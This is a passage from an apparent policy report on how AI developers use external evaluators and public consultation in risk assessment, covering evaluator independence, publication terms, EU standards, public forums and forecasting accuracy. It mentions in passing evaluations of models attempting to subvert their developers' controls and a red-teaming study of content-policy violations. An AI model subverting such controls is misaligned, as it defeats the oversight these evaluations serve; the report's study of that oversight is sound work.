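| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face break-in | After the incident | Done; findings published |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Attempts by models to subvert controls | Training, testing, internal use | Agreed; two reports promised |
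| OpenAI | METR, inside the company | Unwanted behaviour in one large training run | Training | Agreed; a study of monitoring promised in outline |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests | Late training | Starts in December; follow-up promised for 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Inner workings of models | Training | Agreed; some publication promised |
| Google, xAI | Independent testers, auditors or evaluators | Systemic risks; safety controls | Normally before release, under the Code | General commitments under the Code and the accord |
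| Microsoft, Mistral AI | Independent testers | Systemic risks, if their models carry them | Normally before release | General commitment under the Code |
| Meta | Independent auditors or evaluators | Safety controls | – | Promised under the accord |

The companies in the last three rows may also consult experts in ways that these commitments don't mention. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements focus mostly on the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes. SecureBio is the only biology specialist involved. OpenAI's four pilots may have no place for a virologist or a power-grid engineer who knows a great deal about how an attack would unfold.

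Developers' arrangements with external evaluators also cover the evaluators' findings. The public learns what a developer changed in response only if someone publishes that information. Signatories of the Code must at least tell the AI Office whether and how external evaluators influenced a release decision.

### Does this meet the September pledge?

Several researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She considers conversations with staff important because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked.

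Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a training run may well stay silent under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

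Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also objected. They think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They are in dispute with the company, but they know how it deals with outside investigators. The newsletter also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Even so, thezvi welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary and the partners are mostly credible.

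Even with access, outside experts may have too much material to review themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Six evaluators with four months will have more time, but they will also have to examine a whole development process.

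### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

At a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in usual practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluators are meant to correct this, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can pick lenient ones. They are also less of a check if the company approves their staff and decides whom they interview. Mother Jones' main complaint about OpenAI is that it has all three powers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm most of this.

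It is reasonable for a developer to have some control over an outside evaluator's staffing. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves, and METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys this year and later probed its systems, apparently without reaching sensitive information. But a company that can reject people for security reasons could also use that power to keep out a persistent critic. Requiring the company to give its reasons to somebody independent would make such misuse harder.

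How outside experts are paid is easier to fix than how they are selected. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may not be strictly dependent on them, but it would still have an interest in protecting the partnership.

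Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to refuse bad terms. But organisations that specialise in examining unreleased models still depend on developers for access, so even unpaid evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

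Evaluators and developers have answered these concerns partly with independence criteria. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules work better for shareholdings, which are easy to identify, than for long collaborations. Apollo, for example, had worked with OpenAI on several studies before the pilot. That experience helps Apollo know where to look, but may also make it awkward for Apollo to criticise methods it helped to test.

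The right to publish is the stronger safeguard, because a company gains less from choosing a friendly evaluator if everyone can read and criticise the result. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies at first sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also asked for time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a company ignored its own rules.

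Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't let Anthropic veto findings about risk, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how these terms work in practice. METR freely published its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

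METR was able to list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that its conclusions rest largely on material they can't see. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator with the same access would help more here than a longer public report.

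OpenAI's terms are stricter in some respects. Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For those models, which may be the company's most capable, the public will have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee, which gets the unredacted version. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers may not learn what was left out.

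### The AI Office's search for standards

Regulators could weaken the link between developers and evaluators by deciding who qualifies as an evaluator. While experts were still drafting the Code, the think tank interface proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators, and that developers be excused from outside assessment only if they searched for an evaluator for four weeks and found none. The Code has a similar exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, but no accreditation scheme.

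The AI Office has since begun developing a system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an online workshop in July 2026, at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a first proposal. The proposal would require evaluators to know the risk in question, be skilled in testing models, and be independent of the developer in much the same sense as under the Code. Participants generally liked it but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, which would decide a case like Accenture's. The AI Office published its response in October and said its views may change as the field develops.

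A scoring system could help a developer defend its choice of evaluator and make it harder to pass off a business partner as independent. It could also favour the few organisations that have already tested advanced models, which they could do partly because developers gave them access. The office chose the workshop's participants for that experience, so some of them commented on criteria that may later apply to them. They know the work best, but an expert on epidemics who has never tested models might want different criteria.

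A second workshop, in January 2027, will cover evaluators inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines embedded evaluation as employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's work at Anthropic probably fits this definition, but Transluce's first project does not, according to Transluce's description of it.

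The AI Office's questions for January closely follow the autumn's disputes. It asks what access is appropriate for each assessment, who should settle disagreements about scope, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say how redactions affect its conclusions. It also asks whether individual evaluators should rotate or need a cooling-off period. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer later has a conflict of interest even if she owns no shares in it and her employer takes no fee.

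## How do AI developers consult affected people and the public?

AI developers have asked more than 130,000 people for their views, but mostly about how a chatbot should behave or what they hope for and fear from AI. Developers have hardly ever asked how much risk people would accept, and none of the large consultations has a documented link to a decision about releasing a model. The clearest example of outside advice changing a developer's safety tests is OpenAI's work on users in distress, for which the company consulted clinicians.

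### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that a model uses during training to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, tested whether the public could write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults, recruited to roughly match the population, voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

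According to *C3AI* (2025), the team selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. Staff from both organisations did the rewriting, so Anthropic helped to decide what the public had meant. A statement such as "The AI should be honest" leaves little to interpret, but "The AI should not upset people" could become a rule about tone or about which subjects to refuse.

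The model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own, and it showed less social bias in tests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) regards the process as a step towards more democratic control of AI but warns that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. A principle that matters a great deal to blind users, for instance, could fail because most voters have never needed it. *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. The public's choice of wording could therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

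Anthropic treated the work as research and didn't adopt the public constitution for its products. In March 2024, however, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models, a small change that an outsider can trace back to the vote.

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants to outside teams with ideas for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the winners tried methods such as video discussions and public audits of a model's answers. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. In January 2024, it announced that it would form a team to build on the winners' prototypes, so the grants mainly produced methods and further research.

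By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which compares the views of more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide with the company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries.

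OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility, according to a Longterm Wiki summary. It also released the survey data, so researchers can look for disagreements the company overlooked. For example, overall agreement of 80% could combine near unanimity on medical questions with an even split on political ones.

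None of this was risk assessment. A rule that a chatbot should present several sides of a political dispute describes good behaviour, but not how often the model may break the rule or how much harm that would cause.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums give people information about a subject and time to discuss it, whereas a survey records what they think before they have had much reason to consider it. According to Democracy Technologies, the three forums on generative AI use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Participants answer the same questions before and after they deliberate, so organisers can see which views changed.

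According to Meta, the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab work with polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country, and they provide internet access and childcare to people who need them. Participants read background material and then meet online in groups of eight to ten, where an automated moderator manages speaking turns. Between discussions, they question a panel of experts. Stanford publishes the results.

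The October 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide how chatbots treat users. Majorities in every country thought AI had had a positive impact, according to Social Media Today. Most participants also accepted chatbots that behave like humans or draw on past conversations, as long as users know they do so. A year later, a forum in five other countries discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. An industry-wide forum on agents followed in November 2025.

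A developer could ask participants in such a forum how many mistaken purchases per million would be tolerable from an agent that shops for its users, and whether their answer changes when the mistake empties a pensioner's account. Meta instead asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which implies that agents should be proactive. Participants who disagree can say so in the discussion, but the forum's main question doesn't cover that choice.

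Meta says the findings inform its products and policies. Its one concrete example comes from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, after which the company gave creators of public virtual worlds a tool that automatically detects speech and helps to mute it. Meta's account, updated in March 2026, contains no comparable example from the three AI forums.

### Interviewing 80,000 people

AI lets developers interview far more people than a research team could talk to. Anthropic says it first tried an automated interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents the results. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions, adapted its follow-ups to each answer, and worked in 70 languages. Claude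 then sorted the answers into categories.

Respondents worried most often about unreliable answers (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 13% mentioned malicious use, including cyberattacks and weapons, and 7% mentioned existential risk, including AI that people can't control. These last two worries are close to risks that signatories of the Code must always assess. Unreliable answers aren't on that list, although a confident false answer can also do serious harm when a model serves millions of people.

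Risk assessors could follow up on some of the interview findings. About 12% of respondents raised emotional dependence on AI as a harm, and 5%, or roughly 4,000 people, said they had already seen it. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, and people without a job were twice as likely as average to describe some experience of dependence. A developer could interview some of these people again, ask what responses they got from the model, and write tests based on the answers.

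The percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of how common a harm is. Anthropic recruited only people who already used Claude, and its interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic acknowledges both limitations. About 23,000 respondents lived in North America and 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

A second project included non-users. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States for Anthropic and weighted the answers to match the population aged 16 and over. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. The share worried about job losses is almost three times as high as among Claude users, but much of the gap may come from the method, because YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms, while the interviewer let Claude users name their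 own.

Anthropic says the interviews inform "how we build Claude" and have pointed it towards new research questions. It presents the national survey as a baseline that it will repeat, and links the findings to its proposals for legislation. It does not name a change to a model, a test or a risk threshold in either case. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a further survey, which began in April 2026 and asks how people see AI changing their work.

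### Clinicians and users in distress

OpenAI's work on mental health addressed a specific harm and affected how the company tests its models. In October 2025, the company reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They wrote ideal replies, advised on what a good reply should contain, and rated replies from different models.

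OpenAI also published estimates of how many people were affected. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive had put weekly users at 800 million that month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change as its methods improve.

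Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies from different models. They judged that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, which suggests that even specialists have no single standard for a good reply. OpenAI's headline claim was a larger fall, of 65% to 80%, in replies that did not meet the company's own standard. All of these figures come from OpenAI.

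OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its new models. The public exercises lack this step. A clinician who points out that a model agrees too readily with a delusion can help design a test for this, and the developer then has to run that test on every later model.

The same month, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI with eight members, mostly researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. The council advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

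OpenAI described both groups by their professional expertise. It did not mention including people who had turned to ChatGPT in a crisis, or their families. A former patient might explain, for example, why she closed the chat as soon as a helpline number appeared, and perhaps what would have kept her talking.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Reported use | Behaviour or risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
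| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Principles for a chatbot | Research model; one principle added to Claude's constitution | Behaviour |
| OpenAI's democratic inputs grants, 2023–24 | Ten funded teams and their participants | Ways for the public to set rules for AI | New team to continue the work | Behaviour |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How models should behave | Some changes to the Model Spec | Behaviour |
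| Meta's forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots | Results published; no specific change named | Behaviour |
| Meta's forum, October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Personalised AI agents | Results published; no specific change named | Behaviour |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Uses and value of AI agents | No specific change named | Behaviour |
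| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes, fears and experiences | Said to inform how the company builds Claude | No stated link to risk assessment |
| Anthropic's national survey, late 2025 | 51,993 people in the US | Hopes, fears and regulation | Baseline for later surveys | No stated link to risk assessment |
| OpenAI's work with clinicians, 2025 | More than 170 clinicians | Replies to users in distress | New replies and additional safety tests | Both |

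### What the safety frameworks promise

The companies' own frameworks confirm that public input does not extend to decisions about risk. One of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used is whether a developer holds public consultations, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available, when it decides how much risk to tolerate. For full marks, a framework must include a structured process for public input and specify when the company has to obtain regulators' views.

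Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it draws on high-quality research and on information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. The other eleven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero.

The criterion counts for only about 0.9% of a company's overall score, so a company could ignore the public entirely and lose less than one percentage point. It makes up half of an item worth 20% of the marks for setting a risk tolerance. Those marks count for 35% of the section on risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total.

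Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so Meta received no credit for its forums and OpenAI received none for its survey. This is reasonable for the question they asked, because consulting people about how a chatbot should behave is not the same as consulting them about how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended, so its score of zero applies to the May 2025 version. According to Stelling and colleagues, the new version moves away from the company's earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. This change gives Anthropic more discretion over how much risk to accept, which strengthens the case for public input, but it doesn't commit the company to seeking any. To earn a better score, the company would have to describe who gets a say in that judgement and when.

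### Why participation stayed rare

Public consultation was even less common before these exercises began. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, but they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than describe projects they had run. When they mentioned contact with outsiders, they usually meant experts who gave feedback on a product.

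Limited money and time made consultation difficult. It was also often unclear who should lead it, and companies didn't reward the employees who took it on. One interviewee suggested that publishing the details could give away intellectual property. Withholding them makes it harder for companies to learn from one another's mistakes.

General-purpose models made consultation harder. Employees who worked on a particular product could ask likely users about it and get clear answers. One interviewee described a project in which members of the public discussed the possible benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. The interviewee thought that a specific technology might have given people something to react to. For a systemic risk assessment, this suggests consulting people about specific uses of AI, such as asking parents about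 a voice companion for children, rather than about "AI and society".

The sample in the study by Groves and colleagues was small and came entirely from Europe and North America. They sent 47 personal invitations, and twelve people explicitly declined. Companies have also done a good deal of consultation since then, but the later survey by Kallina and colleagues suggests that the best-known consultations are still exceptions.

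### Legitimacy without influence

Critics call it "participation-washing" when a company uses consultation to appear accountable while keeping every decision to itself. Some people who run consultations share this worry. One employee told Groves and colleagues that coworkers had sent the team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described how a conversation with a few Black people could be taken as proof that a product was fair. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the companies they studied had little lasting effect and gave participants no decision-making power.

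They also sorted the methods by Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a 1969 scale that runs from manipulation to citizen control. They classed surveys as non-participation, the lowest category, consultation and workshops as tokenism, and citizens' juries and other deliberative methods as forms of citizen power. This places Meta's 503-person forum far above Anthropic's survey of 52,000 people. The ranking is too generous to Meta, because its participants deliberated but the company decided what to do with the result.

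Democracy Technologies quotes a speaker named Rose, who answers doubts about Meta's motives by saying that "the commitment is very real" and that more diverse input can only improve the company's innovations. Meta adds that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so their influence may appear slowly and in several decisions. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. OpenAI makes a broader claim in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it presents public feedback as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

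The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and to understand the reasons for it, a principle the organisers at Stanford rely on. Meta's forums satisfy the first right fairly well. They do less for the second, because participants learn what their group concluded but not why Meta then followed or rejected it.

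The charge is therefore strongest where a company says only that public views "inform" its work. It is weaker for the disability principle in Claude's constitution and for OpenAI's 2025 survey, after which OpenAI sorted proposals into those it adopted, deferred and rejected. In both cases, though, the company chose the question and judged the answers. A developer could go further at little risk to itself. Before holding a forum, it could announce which decision is still open and promise to explain publicly if it departs from the participants' view.

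A developer might also let somebody else run the consultation. In Anthropic's national survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. By comparison, 43% trusted independent experts.

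## Does consultation make a risk assessment better?

Consultation can help a developer find risks it has overlooked, because people with different backgrounds notice different harms. It is less clear that consultation makes estimates more accurate. Most of the biologists and forecasters in one large study expected AI to reach a certain level of skill in virology only after 2030, but a model reached it within months. Environmental agencies have involved outsiders for decades, and their best results have tended to come from letting participants share in the decision, which goes further than consultation.

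### Four measures of quality

An assessment can improve in one respect and get worse in another, so a developer should measure four things separately.

| Measure | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant risks found | Risks that the developer adds because of the consultation, and that reviewers judge relevant without knowing who raised them | Counting every suggestion would reward long lists |
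| Accuracy of estimates | The gap between the estimated probability or severity and what later happens | Severe harms are too rare to check most estimates |
| Changes to safeguards | Changes that the developer would not have made otherwise | The developer may already have planned them |
| Trust in the result | The share of a particular group that believes the assessment, before and after the consultation | People can trust a poor assessment |

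Suppose a developer adds a feature that lets its model phone people on a user's behalf. A helpline for victims of domestic abuse warns that a man could use it to call his former partner hundreds of times in different voices. The developer has found a relevant risk, but it might still misjudge the number of victims by a factor of ten or leave the feature unchanged. Even then, the helpline's callers might believe the developer's published assessment.

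Forecasters often measure accuracy by squaring the difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09, while someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. This method works well for questions that come up often and resolve soon, such as how many users will report unwanted calls next month.

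To measure how consultation changed its safeguards, a developer needs a dated record of what it had planned before it consulted anyone. The assessments that online platforms have published under the DSA seldom allow this before-and-after comparison.

### Why varied knowledge matters more than numbers

Suppose the developer has overlooked the risk of harassment by phone and consults five groups, each of which has a 0.2 probability of noticing it. If the groups notice things independently, the probability that all five miss the risk is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the probability that at least one notices it is about 0.67.

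If all five groups share the same knowledge, they all notice the risk or all miss it, and the probability stays at 0.2. Two independent groups would raise it to 0.36, so the developer gains more from adding one group with new knowledge than from adding any number of groups that know the same things.

Most real groups are somewhere in between. If three of the five are security firms that read the same reports, the developer has only about three independent sources, and the probability that at least one notices the risk is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 0.49. Groups also differ in how much they know about a particular danger. A helpline that talks to victims every day might have a 0.7 probability of noticing the harassment risk, which would be a better chance than the five average groups have together.

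The developer also has to recognise a good warning. Suppose a single employee reads all the notes and has an even chance of dismissing this warning, whoever gave it. The probability that the developer lists the risk then falls from 0.67 to about 0.34. If a different employee read each group's notes, and each independently recognised the warning half the time, the probability would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. It therefore helps to have different kinds of people read the notes.

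The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of five independent groups has a probability of 0.2 of raising the same mistaken concern, the developer will probably hear it from at least one of them. Consulting more groups produces a longer list of concerns, which someone has to check. The calculation also doesn't measure accuracy, because all five groups can notice a danger without knowing how common it is.

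### Do people's backgrounds change which harms they find?

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the background of the people who examine a model affects the results. The researchers had 225 people try to make a model break a content policy, then had 286 people judge the resulting 8,360 conversations. For conversations that attacked people of a particular gender, race or combination of the two, the researchers compared judges who belonged to the attacked group with judges who didn't.

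Members of the attacked group thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders, a gap that chance would rarely produce. For discriminatory stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined result for both rules is less reliable, because the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither matches their 41% rate for each rule separately.

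The judges' written reasons help explain the gap. Members of the attacked group objected more often to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they did not object.

The researchers assigned half the attacks on each group to its own members, who were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model misbehave. The study gives developers good reason to ask the people a reply targets whether it is hateful, but it doesn't show that those people would find more ways to provoke such replies.

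There is also no independent standard for judging whether 50% is more accurate than 41%. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group deserve priority because they are the people affected and know the slurs and stereotypes used against them. This argument is persuasive for hate speech, where the effect on the group is a large part of the harm. It would be much less persuasive for judging, for example, whether a set of instructions could disable a power station.

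The researchers also compared the subjects attackers chose with those of conversations that real users had flagged as unsatisfactory. In samples of up to 4,000 conversations, advice and recommendations accounted for about 30% of what users flagged but only about 1% of the STAR conversations. The share was even lower in two earlier testing projects, by Anthropic and at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some of this gap was deliberate, since STAR concentrated on particular rules, and many of the users' complaints may have been about annoyances. But ordinary users evidently run into problems in areas that hired attackers seldom test, so they count as a separate source of knowledge in the calculation above.

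In scenario-writing studies, people imagine harms before they occur. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), researchers invited several stakeholder groups to write scenarios about generative AI in the news. The paper reports new kinds of harm and differences between the groups in the harms and remedies they described. The scenarios also explained why somebody might cause the harm, which a bare list of risks would leave out.

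*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) used scenarios to find out what laypeople wanted done about AI's harms and whom they wanted to hold accountable. A developer could use such answers to list possible risks and safeguards, but it would still have to test whether its model could cause those harms and whether the safeguards would work.

What a developer can learn from consultation also depends on how it asks about risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of scenario. One described only a use of AI, and participants had to think of something that could go wrong and judge how likely it was. The other included a failure, and participants judged how likely it was and described a possible consequence. A developer that shows people a finished list of risks is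 using the second format. It can learn which of those risks worry them, but their agreement doesn't mean the consultation identified a new risk.

### How accurate are experts' forecasts?

The clearest check on experts' accuracy comes from a 2025 study of biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

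The median expert put it at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

The experts were therefore wrong about the date by at least five years. A developer that relied on their timing would have used the 0.3% figure in 2025, even though AI had already met the condition under which they gave a figure five times as high. Testing the model corrected this error, which the same experts might well have repeated in further interviews.

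Including participants with two quite different backgrounds also didn't help much. More than half of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, while the superforecasters were skilled at prediction in general. But both groups expected AI to reach the dangerous capabilities only around 2030. Knowing how to grow a virus doesn't help anyone predict how fast AI will improve, and people in different fields can still share the same view of AI progress.

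Nobody can check the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% in a reasonable time, so this doesn't mean that they were wrong. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, the probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 97%. At 1.5%, it would still be about 86%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A developer can learn more about a panel's accuracy by adding questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how the model will score on next month's tests, although a panel that does well on these may still misjudge rare disasters.

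The experts also estimated how much safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert expected the annual risk to be 1.25%. The median forecast was 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. This is a reason to consider both measures, but the reduction is a forecast, so a developer shouldn't report it as measured.

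In a later exercise, experts and superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial by the company Active Site, which tested whether access to language models helped beginners do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

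Some of this convergence may be learning, and some may be conformity. A developer can't separate the two if it shows panel members new test results and each other's estimates at the same time. It could instead show the results first, collect private estimates, and then share those estimates with the panel.

### What environmental decisions can tell AI developers

Far more research exists on public participation in environmental decisions. Beierle (2002), in *The Quality of Stakeholder‐Based Decisions*, reviewed 239 published case studies and found that most contained evidence of better decisions, new information or new ideas. Beierle (2000), a working paper with the same title, describes the method and the counts in more detail.

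Researchers screened more than 1,800 case studies of public involvement in the United States since 1970 and chose 239. More than 80% of those concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park. For each case, a researcher recorded more than 100 features and usually scored them low, medium or high. The score for the quality of the outcome combined eight criteria, including whether the decision was more cost-effective than the likely alternative and whether participants contributed information that would otherwise have been missing.

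Of the 172 cases the researchers could score for outcome quality, 117 (68%) scored high. On the criterion closest to finding overlooked risks, participants added information in 49 of the 58 cases with usable evidence. No criterion involved comparing a risk estimate with later events, so the review provides little evidence about accuracy.

More intensive processes scored higher:

| Type of process | Cases scored | High outcome quality |
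|---|---|---|
| Public meetings, hearings and workshops | 30 | 16 (53%) |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 54 | 37 (69%) |
| Negotiations and mediations | 47 | 38 (81%) |

Beierle suggests that opponents who have to reach agreement will test each other's evidence and bring in independent experts. At a contaminated nuclear site in Fernald, Ohio, a committee that worked by consensus helped design a clean-up plan that the US Department of Energy credited with saving more than $2 billion. But Beierle also points out that consensus processes tend to last longer, have more money and attract more committed people, any of which could improve a decision.

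The participants often had more expertise than the word "public" suggests. In roughly 40% of the cases with enough information, most participants had considerable technical knowledge, and in only about 15% of cases they had little obvious expertise. However, Beierle found only a weak correlation (0.22) between the technical resources available to participants and the quality of the outcome, partly because some well-informed groups had no way to influence the decision.

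A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group, so the researchers usually had to rely on what participants or authors thought would have happened without consultation. Authors may also prefer to write about successes. Beierle thinks this did not affect his main conclusions, since many cases came from dissertations and other studies that compared several processes, and few authors defined success as the quality of the decision. His defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the same agencies would have decided without public involvement.

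Jens Newig and his colleagues have since built a database of more than 300 environmental decisions in over 20 democracies, including some made with very little participation. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025) describe the method in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* Three researchers independently read and scored each case, and the team averaged their scores. They rated each decision from −4, the worst conceivable result for the environment, to 4, the best, relative to what would have happened if nothing had changed. For example, a plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London got 2.6.

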